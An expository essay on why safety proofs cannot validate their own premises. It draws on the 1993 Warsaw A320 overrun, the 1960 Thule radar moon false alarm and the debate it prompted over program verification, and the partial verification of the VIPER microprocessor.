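# Why a safety argument cannot be validated purely within the formal system that states it

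## The claim, its terms and the three ways a chain of justification can end

A safety argument gives reasons to believe that a system, such as an aircraft or a computer program, will not cause serious harm in use. Engineers sometimes state the central part of such an argument in a *formal system*, a precise language with axioms and inference rules, so that a person or a program can check the proof step by step. The proof is about a *model*, a simplified description of the system or its surroundings. Its conclusion is typically that the model meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system has to do.

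A proof of this kind cannot show that its model fits the real machine, that its specification captures what people wanted, or that the rules and software behind it are reliable. Support for those points has to come from elsewhere, and that support can be questioned in turn. Philosophers have discussed this general problem since antiquity, and an aircraft accident in 1993 illustrates most of the engineering version.

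### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board. An A320 stops using wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers. The reversers turn engine thrust against the direction of travel, and the spoilers are wing panels that rise to reduce lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels. Reverse thrust in flight would be catastrophic, so the control system blocks it until sensors indicate a landing.

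The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the exact conditions. Once selected by the crew, the ground spoilers extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning at more than the equivalent of 72 knots. The thrust reversers worked only if the shock absorbers on both main gears had compressed. The crew could not override these conditions for either system.

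These conditions rested on the assumption that an aircraft on the runway will very soon have weight on both main gears or, failing that, fast-turning wheels. At Warsaw the assumption failed for nine seconds. The crew had heard warnings of windshear and flew a fast approach, and a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown, against a permitted 10, further raised their speed over the ground. The pilot was banking right against a crosswind, and the right gear touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The airspeed was 151.5 knots, when the commission would have expected about 130. The flight recorder did not register the left gear until 1,525 metres, and the spoilers were fully up two seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

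Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, modelled the landing using estimates for some of the aerodynamic values. By his figures, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes when the nose wheel came down, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both main shock absorbers takes about 12.6 tonnes, so the load test failed because of the aircraft's speed and bank. Worn tyres under so light a load will aquaplane on standing water, which means that they slide on a film of water instead of rolling. The wheels therefore never reached the speed that the wheel-speed test required. Because the load test had failed, the reversers would have stayed locked even if the wheels had spun up normally.

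The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. Leyman was less willing to single anything out. In his model, removing the nine-second delay alone cuts the stopping distance from 3,160 metres to 2,745, just inside the runway, but flying within the speed and tailwind limits of Lufthansa's manual cuts it to 2,225. Neither account includes a software fault. The textbook *Software Engineering*, in its section *Reliability requirements*, goes further and reports that the inquiry found the braking software had worked as specified. The commission did not use those words, but its second-by-second table is consistent with them.

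### A valid proof with a false premise

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers on software requirements, developed a scheme during the 1990s that shows where the trouble lay. They published it in full in 1997 as "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". It separates three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, is a condition in the world that the customer wants. A specification, S, describes how the machine will behave, using only the signals that the machine shares with the world. An *environment assumption*, W, is a statement about the surroundings that the proof uses and does not prove. The designers' task is to show that

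W, S ⊢ R

where the turnstile symbol means that R can be derived from what stands to its left. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E for W and stresses that R must follow from the two premises with no further knowledge of the environment. W is there because the machine has no direct access to most of what R is about. No sensor on an A320 detects "landed". There are switches on the shock absorbers and counters on the wheels, and W has to connect them to the runway.

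Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the scheme with a simplified runway overrun in which wheel rotation alone controls reverse thrust:

- W1: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- W2: the sensors give pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the sensors give pulses.
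- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The proof takes two lines. S and W2 imply "reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheels are turning", and with W1, this implies R. If the aircraft aquaplanes, it is moving on the runway but its wheels are not turning, so the sensors give no pulses and reverse thrust is unavailable. S and W2 are true in this case, but W1 and R are false. The proof contains no mistake, so checking it again would not have revealed that W1 could be false.

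The real landing logic has the same form but a more complicated W, roughly "the aircraft is on the ground if and only if both shock absorbers have compressed or both sets of wheels are turning fast". (This is a reconstruction, and the accident report mentions no formal proof of the logic.) The implication from the sensor signals to being on the ground protects against spoilers rising in flight, and nothing at Warsaw contradicted it. The converse, that an aircraft on the ground will produce those signals, failed.

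In engineering, *verification* means showing that a description of a system meets its specification. *Validation* means showing that the specification, the model and the assumptions fit the real need and the real world. The *model-world gap* is any difference between a model and the thing it describes, and no proof inside the model can measure it.

W also covers more than physics. Leyman calculated that the landing logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's own manual let pilots add 15 knots when they feared windshear, while Lufthansa's let them add 20. The safety margin was therefore 8 knots under Airbus's manual and 3 under Lufthansa's, in winds that might reach 30. Part of the truth of W thus depended on a sentence in an airline's handbook, which is probably not unusual. Jackson warns that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited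 number of exceptions.

### The regress argument

W can sometimes be proved as well, but the new proof has premises of its own. Godfrey and colleagues use the example of a traffic light that never shows green in two crossing directions. A proof that cars will not collide has to assume that drivers obey the lights and that cars work. Steel walls that rise out of the road on red would remove the need to trust drivers, but the argument would then depend on the walls' machinery and power supply.

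The general argument runs as follows, with the status of each step in brackets.

1. A safety proof derives R from premises W and S in a formal system. (Definition.)
2. If the rules of the system are sound, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, then R is true wherever W and S are both true. Where either is false, R may be true or false. (Logical truth.)
3. The proof therefore supports the belief that an actual aircraft is safe only in combination with other claims: that W and S are true of that aircraft, that R expresses what people mean by "safe", that the rules are sound, and that whoever checked the proof did so correctly. (Logical consequence of step 2.)
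4. A statement that is true by logic alone is true of wet runways and dry ones alike. Any claim that tells them apart needs premises with content about the world. (Logical truth.)
5. Deriving W from deeper premises thus leaves those premises in the position that W used to occupy. (Logical consequence of step 4.)
6. If the remaining claims have any support, it comes from an *external layer*, which is any check that draws on something outside the argument, such as a test, a reviewer or a stronger theory. (Logical consequence, given the definition.)
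7. The external layers that people actually use sometimes fail. (Empirical.)
8. A check that can fail needs support too. (Neither logical nor empirical. It is a principle about justification, and one can reject it.)
9. Applying steps 6 to 8 again and again produces a series with no built-in last member, the *regress of validation*. (Logical consequence.)
10. People run out of time and money, and they stop. (Empirical.)

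Step 7 is fairly obvious, and the Warsaw inquiry illustrates it. The commission had the flight recorder's data, but it described the same airspeed reading, 158.8 knots at 50 feet, as about 20 knots too fast on one page and about 30 on another. (The recommended speed was 130 knots, so 30 is nearer.) It also gave two different accounts of the condition that had to be met before the wheel brakes would work. These slips don't change the commission's findings, but they show that someone also has to check an official investigation, even one working from good records.

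The argument does not imply that W is usually, or even often, false. How often it is false varies between systems, and one can only find out by examining each system.

The *trusted base* is everything the proof does not cover that must work correctly for its conclusion to hold in practice. For a landing system it might include the sensors, the processor and the compiler that turned the program into machine code. It also includes the *proof checker*, a program that accepts or rejects formal proofs. Engineers call its central part the kernel. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. It includes any formal proof, along with the tests, reviews and operating records that are meant to support the proof's premises.

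### Three questions that people run together

"Has anyone proved that it is safe?" can combine three separate questions: whether the specification says what people wanted, whether the model fits the machine and its surroundings, and whether the proof itself is sound. In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) makes similar distinctions. He divides verification into checking the program against the specification and checking the specification against the stated requirements, assuming the stated facts about the surroundings hold. For him, validation means checking whether the developers found all the relevant requirements and facts.

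Finding out what people wanted partly means asking them, and their answers can be hard to pin down. Making reverse thrust "available only on the ground" could leave a crew without it as they run out of runway. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override, which suggests that the requirement itself may have been incomplete. It is also unclear whether the aircraft was on the ground when its wings still carried five-sixths of its weight. Jackson raises the same kind of difficulty about whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight in airline software. If we defined "on the ground" as "both shock absorbers have compressed", the assumption about the load test would be true by definition, and Warsaw would no longer count against it. But a definition like this can move an error from the model into the requirement without removing it. The requirement would now allow reverse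 thrust only after the shock absorbers had compressed, which is not what a pilot on a short wet runway needs.

Whether the model fits has to be settled by measurement. Godfrey and colleagues distinguish proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from showing that the model is correct, which is empirical work. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had earlier argued that every computer acts on the world through a model that leaves most of the world out. The question of fit applies to the machine as well as its surroundings. Jackson allows programmers to treat a computer as a formal system, on the grounds that its makers have built it carefully enough for the manual's description to be reliable in practice. That seems fair for most computers, but it relies on manufacturing experience. Godfrey and colleagues add that for systems that learn their behaviour from data, even S becomes informal.

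The remaining question is whether the proof is sound, which is the easiest part to automate. Easterbrook considers checking a program against its specification entirely objective, provided the specification is precise enough and we know all the properties of the program and of the computer running it. Those conditions again raise the question of whether the model fits. Soundness also has its own limit, since by Gödel's theorem a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Soundness was not in doubt in the runway example, however.

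### How a chain of reasons can end

The regress of validation is a special case of an old sceptical argument, which ancient writers credited to Agrippa, a philosopher who probably lived in the first century CE. If someone asks for the reason behind a claim, then for the reason behind that reason, and so on, the series either never ends, returns to something already used, or stops at a claim with no reason behind it. Agrippa's school took this as grounds for suspending judgment about everything. Most later philosophers have tried to show that one of the three outcomes is harmless.

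Infinitists accept an endless chain of reasons. They hold that a belief can be justified if a further reason is available whenever someone asks for one, even if nobody has stated them all. This suits how engineers keep investigating a system after it enters service. It helps less when somebody must sign the certificate, because by then people have carried out only a finite number of checks and cannot yet rely on reasons they might find later to keep anyone safe.

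Coherentists accept the circle, or rather deny that justification runs in a line. They hold that beliefs support one another, and that a belief is justified by fitting with the rest. Much of the evidence in safety work is like this, as when recorder data, tyre marks and a manufacturer's calculation all point to the same conclusion. The standard objection is that beliefs can fit together and still be wrong, and Warsaw is a small example. Shock-absorber load and wheel speed look like independent evidence of a landing. For several seconds both indicated "not landed", and they agreed partly because both were affected by too little weight resting on the wheels.

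Foundationalists accept the stopping point but deny that it has to be arbitrary. They hold that some beliefs, perhaps direct observations or very simple steps of logic, are justified without support from other beliefs. They therefore reject step 8 of the numbered argument as a universal rule. It is hard to say which beliefs qualify. Older versions of foundationalism required certainty, which would exclude any instrument reading. In modest versions, a basic belief stands until there is evidence against it, and to an outsider engineering practice looks most like this. Godfrey and colleagues suggest deciding where to stop by considering how likely an assumption is to fail and how serious the consequences would be. For example, the designer of a traffic light can ignore power cuts in a city that has few of them. This rule of thumb is sensible, but applying it here relies on a further claim about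 the world, that power cuts are rare in that city.

None of the three answers lets a proof validate its own premises. They are objections to the sceptic's next step, from "cannot be validated from within", which concerns where a safety argument's support comes from, to "cannot be justifiably believed", which concerns how much support it has. The A320 that crashed at Warsaw had completed 6,721 flights. Someone who believed, because of a record like that, that landed aircraft put weight on their wheels had good reasons, all of them from outside any proof, but the belief was false on one wet afternoon. Such reasons remain open to a *defeater*, which is information that, if believed, would remove the justification for a claim. One was available before the accident to anyone who compared Lufthansa's manual with Airbus's, because Lufthansa's allowed 5 knots more.

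## The 1960 Thule false alarm and the gap between model and world

At Warsaw, an aircraft landed without producing the signals its designers associated with landing. A control system can also receive signals of a nonexistent danger, as happened on 5 October 1960, when computers connected to a new American radar station at Thule, in Greenland, classified echoes from the rising moon as a missile attack. Nobody had proved anything about those computers, but the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith later used the incident to argue that a proof would have made no difference. The philosopher James Fetzer then made a more general case against proofs about programs, and computer scientists were still replying in 2025.

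### The moon in the radar

Thule was the first station of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which the United States Air Force called for within weeks of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official study for the Air Defense Command, describes the design. Four antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, swept two thin fans of radar pulses across the northern sky, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7. A missile climbing from Soviet territory would pass through both. A computer would use the position, course and speed of the missile's echoes to estimate where it would land, giving North America at least 15 minutes' warning.

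The station began operating on 1 October 1960. Four days later the moon rose through the lower fan and, 20 minutes after that, the upper one. The display at the Colorado headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, went to alarm level five, the highest then in use. The moon was more than 80 times as far away as the radar's estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles. But a radar judges distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the limit of that range takes about three hundredths of a second, while one from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the transmitter has sent many more pulses. The computer probably matched the moon's echoes to these later pulses and so calculated that they came from within range.

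In Zave and Jackson's notation, the environment assumption W must have included something like "apart from meteors and atmospheric effects, only missiles return strong echoes in both fans". (This is a reconstruction.) The Air Force's 1957 requirement, as Ray summarises it, aimed at 100 per cent reliability and demanded that the system reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. His summary does not mention the moon, though engineers already knew that the moon reflected radar. According to *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), written by the Pentagon's research and engineering office (ODDR&E) six months after the alarm, people had considered a radar echo from the moon remarkable only a few years before. Transmitters had since become so powerful that such echoes were a nuisance, so leaving the moon out of the exceptions, which had been harmless with older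 radars, was now a serious omission.

A spending limit also contributed to the false alarm. The planners wanted a second kind of radar at Thule to track individual objects and reduce the rate of false alarms, but they left it out of the first phase to stay under the limit. Construction of one such radar began in the month of the moon alarm and ended the following July.

### How people knew that the alarm was false

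*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with the incident. In Smith's account, common sense prevailed at an informal threat-assessment conference because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Smith took the story from a 1972 book that relied on newspaper reports from December 1960.

The official accounts give another reason. Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of where the missiles would land followed it. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department, also report that the system predicted no impact points, and that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, treated the alarm as false. Neither account of the alarm mentions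 Khrushchev, but his part in the story dates back to at least 1961. That year the newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó reported that Roy Slemon, the Canadian air marshal in charge of NORAD that day, had asked where Khrushchev was and been told New York City. Both reasons may have influenced NORAD's judgment.

Other details are less certain. Smith adds that an attempt to override the alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. Ray does not mention an iceberg, but he records that fishing trawlers cut the system's cables and that Thule's second communications route opened only in September 1961. Reports of the supposed attack's size range from one missile, in a newspaper about a year later, to more than a hundred objects, in Time magazine's account of a television re-creation. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives the system's certainty as 99.9 per cent, whereas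 Ray gives an alarm level but no percentage.

The conclusions the incident can support depend on why people dismissed the alarm. Khrushchev's whereabouts were evidence from outside the system. The missing impact points were evidence from the system itself, and they counted against the alarm because they were inconsistent with its other outputs. A simple rule, "no alarm without an impact point", would have caught this error without anyone using common sense. But the same rule would have suppressed a genuine warning if the prediction software had failed, which could well have happened in a station four days old. Someone had to judge whether a false alarm or a software failure was more likely, and in that respect the official accounts do not undermine Smith's moral.

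Engineers then changed the system so that echoes from the moon no longer reached the computer. The next false reports came from electrical interference from test equipment and from vehicles driving near the antennas. After that, satellites and their fragments set off alarms in both fans until the system was modified again in July 1961. These causes belong to the open-ended list of exceptions that Jackson warned about, and the operators found each one by running the station.

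### Smith's argument

Smith, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and at Stanford University, wrote his paper for a 1985 congress of physicians concerned about nuclear war. The United States was then considering a missile defence system with an estimated ten million lines of code. Smith argued that people would not be able to sleep more easily even if engineers could prove such systems correct.

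The argument starts from how people write programs. Before programming a machine that administers drugs, they have to decide how to represent the patient, perhaps by treating absorption as proportional to body weight. The program then works only with that representation, which must leave out almost everything about the patient, such as taste in music, because a model that left out nothing would be as unmanageable as the world. Sometimes an omission matters. Traffic lights that use metal detectors under the road rely on a model in which every vehicle contains plenty of iron, so cyclists can have trouble getting a green light.

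Actions affect even the things a model leaves out, as when the drug enters the whole patient. Smith complains that some theoreticians treat computers as pure mathematics and forget that "we plug them in". A computer therefore affects more than it represents, and no one can tell from its representations whether what they omit matters.

Smith explains that model theory, a branch of logic, deals with the relation between a description or program and a model, and does not cover whether the model resembles anything outside mathematics. He says that for the relation between the model and the world, "we have no theory". That seems too strong, since statistics and experimental design are largely about how well models fit the world. But they provide only degrees of support, and Smith is correct that program verification includes no such methods.

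Smith therefore thinks "proof of correctness" is the wrong name. Such a proof compares a program with its specification. Because people write both in terms of the same model, the proof shows only that the two descriptions are compatible. Smith would call this "relative consistency".

His example is a program for factoring numbers. The specification requires the program, given C, to produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, tries 14, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the specification allows an answer that nobody wanted. With the added conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, it still allows −1 and −14.

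The factoring error is a mismatch between the specification and the programmer's intention, and one trial run exposes it, whereas the Thule error was a mismatch between the model and the world. If someone had written a formal specification for the warning system in 1960, it would probably have included missiles and meteors but omitted the moon, just as the program did. The program would then have matched its specification, and the proof would have succeeded. Writing the specification might have prompted someone to ask what else was in the sky, and Smith accepts that attempting a proof often reveals errors because it forces people to state their model explicitly. But he sees no reason to think it would have revealed this one.

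It is still possible to test how well a model fits the world. An industrial robot that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt can use cameras or force sensors to check whether the wheel is where its model placed it. Smith says that acting on a model often reveals how good it was. This requires adequate senses, the ability to interpret their output, the resources to revise the model, and "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes". The operators at Thule had all of these, because people decided whether a radar warning would send out the bombers. A system that launched missiles within seconds of a warning would lack the chance to recover. A simulation could not replace experience, because it is built from the same kind of model whose fit is in doubt. Smith suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

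### Fetzer and the dispute of 1988–89

Smith's gap lies between a computer's model and its surroundings. *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988, *Communications of the ACM*) describes another inside the computer. It argues that the idea of verifying a program relies on an ambiguity, because "program" can mean either an algorithm or what runs in a machine. An algorithm is a logical structure that people can prove things about deductively, but a running program causes physical events, and its effects depend on the machine.

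Fetzer tied this to a distinction between absolute and relative verification. Absolute verification derives a conclusion from premises that need no evidence, such as definitions and truths of logic, while relative verification uses premises that could be false. An abstract machine exists only as a set of definitions, so its instruction for adding two numbers produces the sum by definition, and a proof that relies on this can be absolute. In a real computer, "this instruction produces the sum" is a generalisation about a piece of silicon. A design mistake, a manufacturing flaw or overheating could make it false, and only observation gives grounds for believing it. Any proof about what the real computer will do is therefore relative. Fetzer concluded that verification as a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance" is not even a theoretical possibility.

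Fetzer was attacking a view that some eminent people had published. Rapaport (2012), in *Can Programs Be Verified?*, quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare as writing that all the consequences of executing a program in any given environment can in principle be deduced from its text. Fetzer denied this claim in its literal form. But Rapaport also quotes a more careful passage, in which Hoare describes relative verification without using the term. Hoare assumes there that someone has established the correctness of the program, its compiler and the hardware, and even then he promises only "a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

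Ten computer scientists signed a joint letter protesting Fetzer's article, and correspondence continued in the journal for months. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Barwise reports that some writers accused Fetzer of misrepresentation or of knowing nothing about the field, and others accused the editor of publishing an irresponsible and dangerous article. Some found merit in Fetzer's position, and one thought he had not gone nearly far enough. The subject was perhaps already sensitive because Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had attacked verification in the same journal in 1979, arguing that people come to believe proofs through a social process that programs do not go through.

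Fetzer's wording explains some of the anger. His argument depends mostly on the phrase "completely reliable", and a reader who misses it will think he is calling verification useless. He was more moderate when he summarised the debate online, in an exchange where Fetzer and Martin (1990) found almost nothing to disagree about. Fetzer wrote that people can run a program based on formal assessment alone if mistakes matter little, as in a video game, but not if it controls radiation therapy. The question was how confident people need to be, and for serious uses he answered that "we cannot know without testing the system".

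The ambiguity remains. egdaylight, a blogger who takes Fetzer's side, complains that computer scientists still say "program" when they mean a mathematical model of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* discusses a view on which programs have both an abstract and a physical side. On that view, Fetzer was right that there are two things to verify, but a proof about the abstract side is still worth having.

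### Ladkin's replies

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studies accidents and had written about the Warsaw crash, thinks that both philosophers overreached. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) replies to Fetzer that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", any behaviour satisfies it, so a one-step proof shows that the program is correct, even as it runs on real hardware. Ladkin concludes that verification is possible and that Fetzer missed this because he ignored specifications.

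The proof is valid, and it refutes the claim that nobody can ever verify a running program. But it works only because the specification allows any behaviour, whereas a safety requirement has to exclude unsafe behaviour. The example does not refute Fetzer's published conclusion, which was about a "generally applicable" method. Ladkin adds that one must also check that the specification is correct.

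Ladkin's 1996 report *Limiting Program Verification* replies to Smith by separating two things that Smith calls models. One is a facsimile, a distinct object that resembles the real one in some respects, such as a tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel. The other is a description of the real thing itself, such as the statement that a bowl holds five oranges. That statement is true even though it omits the oranges' colour. A specification can likewise be a statement about the world, true or false, with no facsimile in between.

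Ladkin supports this with an argument that Bishop Berkeley used against John Locke in the eighteenth century. If people perceived only ideas of objects, they could not tell whether the ideas resembled the objects. Similarly, if designers had access only to their models, they could never judge whether a model fitted the world. They do judge this, so they must have some access to the world independent of their models, and in some cases they could describe the world directly.

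The jacket example seems to refute the claim that every abstraction distorts its subject. It helps less with safety claims, which are usually general, because leaving something out of a general statement amounts to assuming that it makes no difference. "Only missiles return strong echoes in both fans" is a statement about everything in the sky, so someone who asserts it without thinking of the moon has still made a false claim about the moon.

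The argument from Berkeley is also persuasive, but Smith can accept most of it. He too thought that people learn whether a model fits by acting and observing the result. Ladkin's designers have access only to what they observe, and observation is a layer outside the formal system.

Ladkin also offers a way to keep a proof rigorous when parts of the system may fail. One proves "either the hardware has failed or the system does P" rather than "the system does P". For human operators, the equivalent is "if the operators do their part, the system does P". The first statement helps with diagnosis, because if P does not happen, engineers know to check the hardware rather than the program. But it does not indicate how often the hardware fails. Applied to Thule, the method would yield "either missiles are coming or something else is returning echoes like theirs". That would have been true on 5 October,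 but it would not have helped anyone decide whether to launch the bombers.

Ladkin knows of no comparable device for mistaken requirements, which he regards as the logical weak point. He grants that for a drug dispenser or a missile warning system, people may be unable to establish precisely that the system does what its users intend. He thinks complete proof is possible mostly in mathematical cases, such as a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small numbers, and even there he sets hardware failure aside. Smith had called the relation between model and subject "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics. The two agree almost entirely about Thule, though they disagree about how models work in general.

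### Paulson's reply

Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, co-signed one of the 1989 letters about Fetzer's article. He returned to the subject in 2025 in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, where he points out that physicists since Newton have proved theorems about mathematical models of the world and compared the predictions with what happens. The models are all wrong, or at best nobody can show that they are right, yet Newton's was accurate enough to land people on the moon. If a gap between theorem and object made proof pointless, theoretical physics would be pointless too.

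Paulson adds that programmers knowingly make false assumptions, such as that the hardware never overheats. Someone has to deal with each of these, though not necessarily by proof. Fetzer's argument is therefore valid only against anyone who claims that verification can replace testing entirely. Paulson prefers the criticism made by his colleague Avra Cohn, who objected in 1989 to specific exaggerated claims about what people had verified. He also notes that the developers of seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel, still test it.

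John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, came close to holding the view that Fetzer's argument refutes. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), he called it "a mathematical disgrace" that people debug programs, and wanted them to write proofs and have computers check them instead. But he was discussing how to find out whether a program meets its specification, and someone who agrees with him about that can still want to try the finished system on a real machine. So Fetzer had real opponents, but probably fewer than his article suggested.

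The comparison with physics shows that theorems about models can support justified belief, but it does not show that belief in a given model is justified. Newton's laws had held up under more than two centuries of observation before the space age, whereas the Thule system's model of the sky had held up for four days. The physics the designers needed was available, and astronomers could have told them to the minute when the moon would rise, but nobody had included the moon in the model.

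Paulson notes that testing also has limits. An experienced driver can take a car out briefly and predict how it will behave on a steep hill, but software does not allow this kind of inference. He compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Proof can cover all the untested cases at once if its premises hold, which is a good reason to use both proof and testing.

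### Certainty and confidence

These replies do not refute Fetzer's central point that, outside pure mathematics and empty specifications, no proof makes it certain how a physical system will behave. No proof makes it certain how a bridge will behave either, yet people have good reasons for trusting most bridges. Fetzer's remarks about video games and radiation therapy suggest that he did not demand certainty.

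Smith's "relative consistency" can also mislead if it suggests that a proof adds little. Crocker, in another message headed *Fetzer*, argues that verification replaces a large program, likely to contain many errors, with a smaller specification that people have checked separately and that probably contains far fewer. Smith thought specifications were as error-prone as programs. Who is right presumably varies by project, and counting errors could show which. Either way, confidence can grow in steps. Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, rejects the idea that verifiers know nothing until the proof is finished and everything afterwards.

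The obstacle to confidence is practical, and as Smith argued, it is greatest in systems that nobody can test under real conditions and whose first serious mistake may be the last. Thule was not such a system in 1960, because a false alarm caused a few anxious minutes, and its operators found and removed three sources of false alarms in nine months. By Ray's account, that resolved the network's false-alarm problem. Smith describes two later false alerts elsewhere in the American warning systems, both before the end of 1980, that better knowledge of what reflects radar would not have prevented. In one, an operator had loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer that then happened to take over from the main machine. In the other, a faulty chip inserted random digits into the count of incoming missiles.

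## The VIPER microprocessor: what a verified chip had been proved to do

The faulty chip that inserted random digits into the missile count had failed physically. Engineers guard against physical failures by running several chips in parallel and comparing the results, but this does not catch a design mistake, because every copy makes the same one. In the 1980s John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott tried to rule out design mistakes by proof. They worked at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, England, and called their microprocessor VIPER, for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. Only parts of a proof that the chip conformed to its specification existed, although VIPER's promoters advertised it as the first commercially available microprocessor with such a proof.

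### A chip simple enough to reason about

*The VIPER Microprocessor* (Kershaw, 1987) explains why the team wanted a new chip. Human error causes most accidents, so computers could prevent many of them if people could trust computers to run aircraft or nuclear reactors. Existing microprocessors were too complicated for that. Their makers had not specified them fully, and testing even the simplest exhaustively would take billions of years. The chips also tended to carry on after an arithmetic overflow, in which a result too large for its register leaves a badly wrong number there.

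The team addressed this mostly by leaving features out. VIPER had no interrupts (signals that make a processor break off what it is doing), no floating-point arithmetic, and no instructions for multiplying or dividing. It stopped and signalled an error if it met an illegal instruction or an unexpected overflow, or if the memory or another device failed to reply within 63 clock cycles. Only an external reset signal could then restart it.

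The sociologist MacKenzie (1996) records in *Knowing Machines* that in 1986 a government advisory council suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be mandatory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people. New Scientist called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip". In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard 1988). Kershaw had been more careful, and warned that even after a proof, the specification of a program or of its hardware might be wrong.

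### Four descriptions and a chip

With the methods of the 1980s, nobody could prove directly that a circuit of thousands of gates carried out a given set of instructions, so the designers described VIPER at several levels of abstraction. Each description was meant to implement the one above it and specify the one below, so that a chain of smaller proofs could connect the highest level to the lowest.

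- The **top level** is a single function called NEXT. It takes the contents of the memory, the program counter, three registers and two one-bit flags, and gives their contents after one instruction.
- The **major-state model** breaks each instruction into a sequence of events, such as fetching the instruction and performing the arithmetic.
- The **block model** describes the main components, including the instruction decoder and the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), with a drawing of how they connect.
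- The **gate-level description** gives the circuit in enough detail to control the equipment used in making the chips.

The silicon is below all of these. Two American specialists, Brock and Hunt, reviewed the links for NASA. Their *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) describes how far the work on each link had progressed.

### From the top level to the major-state model

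Cullyer proved the first link by hand in about three weeks. RSRE then paid Avra Cohn, Paulson's colleague at Cambridge, to prove it again using HOL, a proof checker. This took six months and more than a million inferences. As Cohn (1988), in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*, explains, an instruction can take 24 routes through the major-state model. She proved for each route that if the model is at its starting event at time n, and is next there d steps later, then

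state(n + d) = NEXT(state(n))

Together, the small steps make the change that the top level requires. For a simple procedure call, d is 4. Cohn also proved that the 24 routes cover every possibility.

Brock and Hunt consider this the most satisfying formal work done on VIPER. But it establishes almost nothing about arithmetic, because the same formal expression represents the ALU at both levels. Proving that f(a, b) = f(a, b) doesn't require knowing what f does. Cohn had to show that the ALU received equivalent inputs at the two levels, but not what it computed from them. If the designers had written a definition that subtracted when told to add, it would have appeared in both descriptions and the proof would still have succeeded. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn says that nobody could usefully call VIPER "verified" on the basis of this proof alone.

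The work turned up errors that Cullyer's hand proof had missed. When the major-state model fetched a new instruction, it checked whether the previous one had been legal. It also checked the program counter after incrementing it twice instead of once. At the top level, the check for illegal instructions failed to allow for instructions that are meant to do nothing, such as a conditional jump whose condition is false.

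None of these errors seems to have been in the chips, and Cohn found this worrying. The manufacturers were already making chips when she began, so she inferred that they could not have been using the specification she was verifying. If an error in that specification did not reach the chip, there was no guarantee that the benefits of a proof about it would either. Cohn asked how much extra security verification could provide while the specification and the chip were so loosely connected, though she meant this as an argument for more research.

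### From the top level to the block model

Cohn had planned to link the major-state model to the block model next, but for technical reasons she tried instead to link the block model directly to the top level. Her finished proof was therefore no longer part of the argument for the chip, and Brock and Hunt describe it as only of historical interest.

The designers had given the block model partly in formulas and partly as a drawing. To prove anything about it, Cohn had to combine the two in one formal description, and she guessed some of the connections from matching names and notes in the text. In her first attempt she swapped the names of two lines, and the results she derived from the faulty description looked plausible. HOL accepted them because every inference was valid. She found the mistake later, and only through what she calls "an unsystematic inspection". A full comparison with the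 top level might have exposed it, but Cohn never completed one.

She did work out what the block model does to the registers for each kind of instruction. To do so, she had to assume that nobody resets the processor partway through an instruction and that the memory time-out never operates. She also assumed that, at the start of each instruction, the time-out counter is below its maximum and no error is being signalled. These assumptions are explicit conditions in the formal theorem, but they are easily left out of an advertisement.

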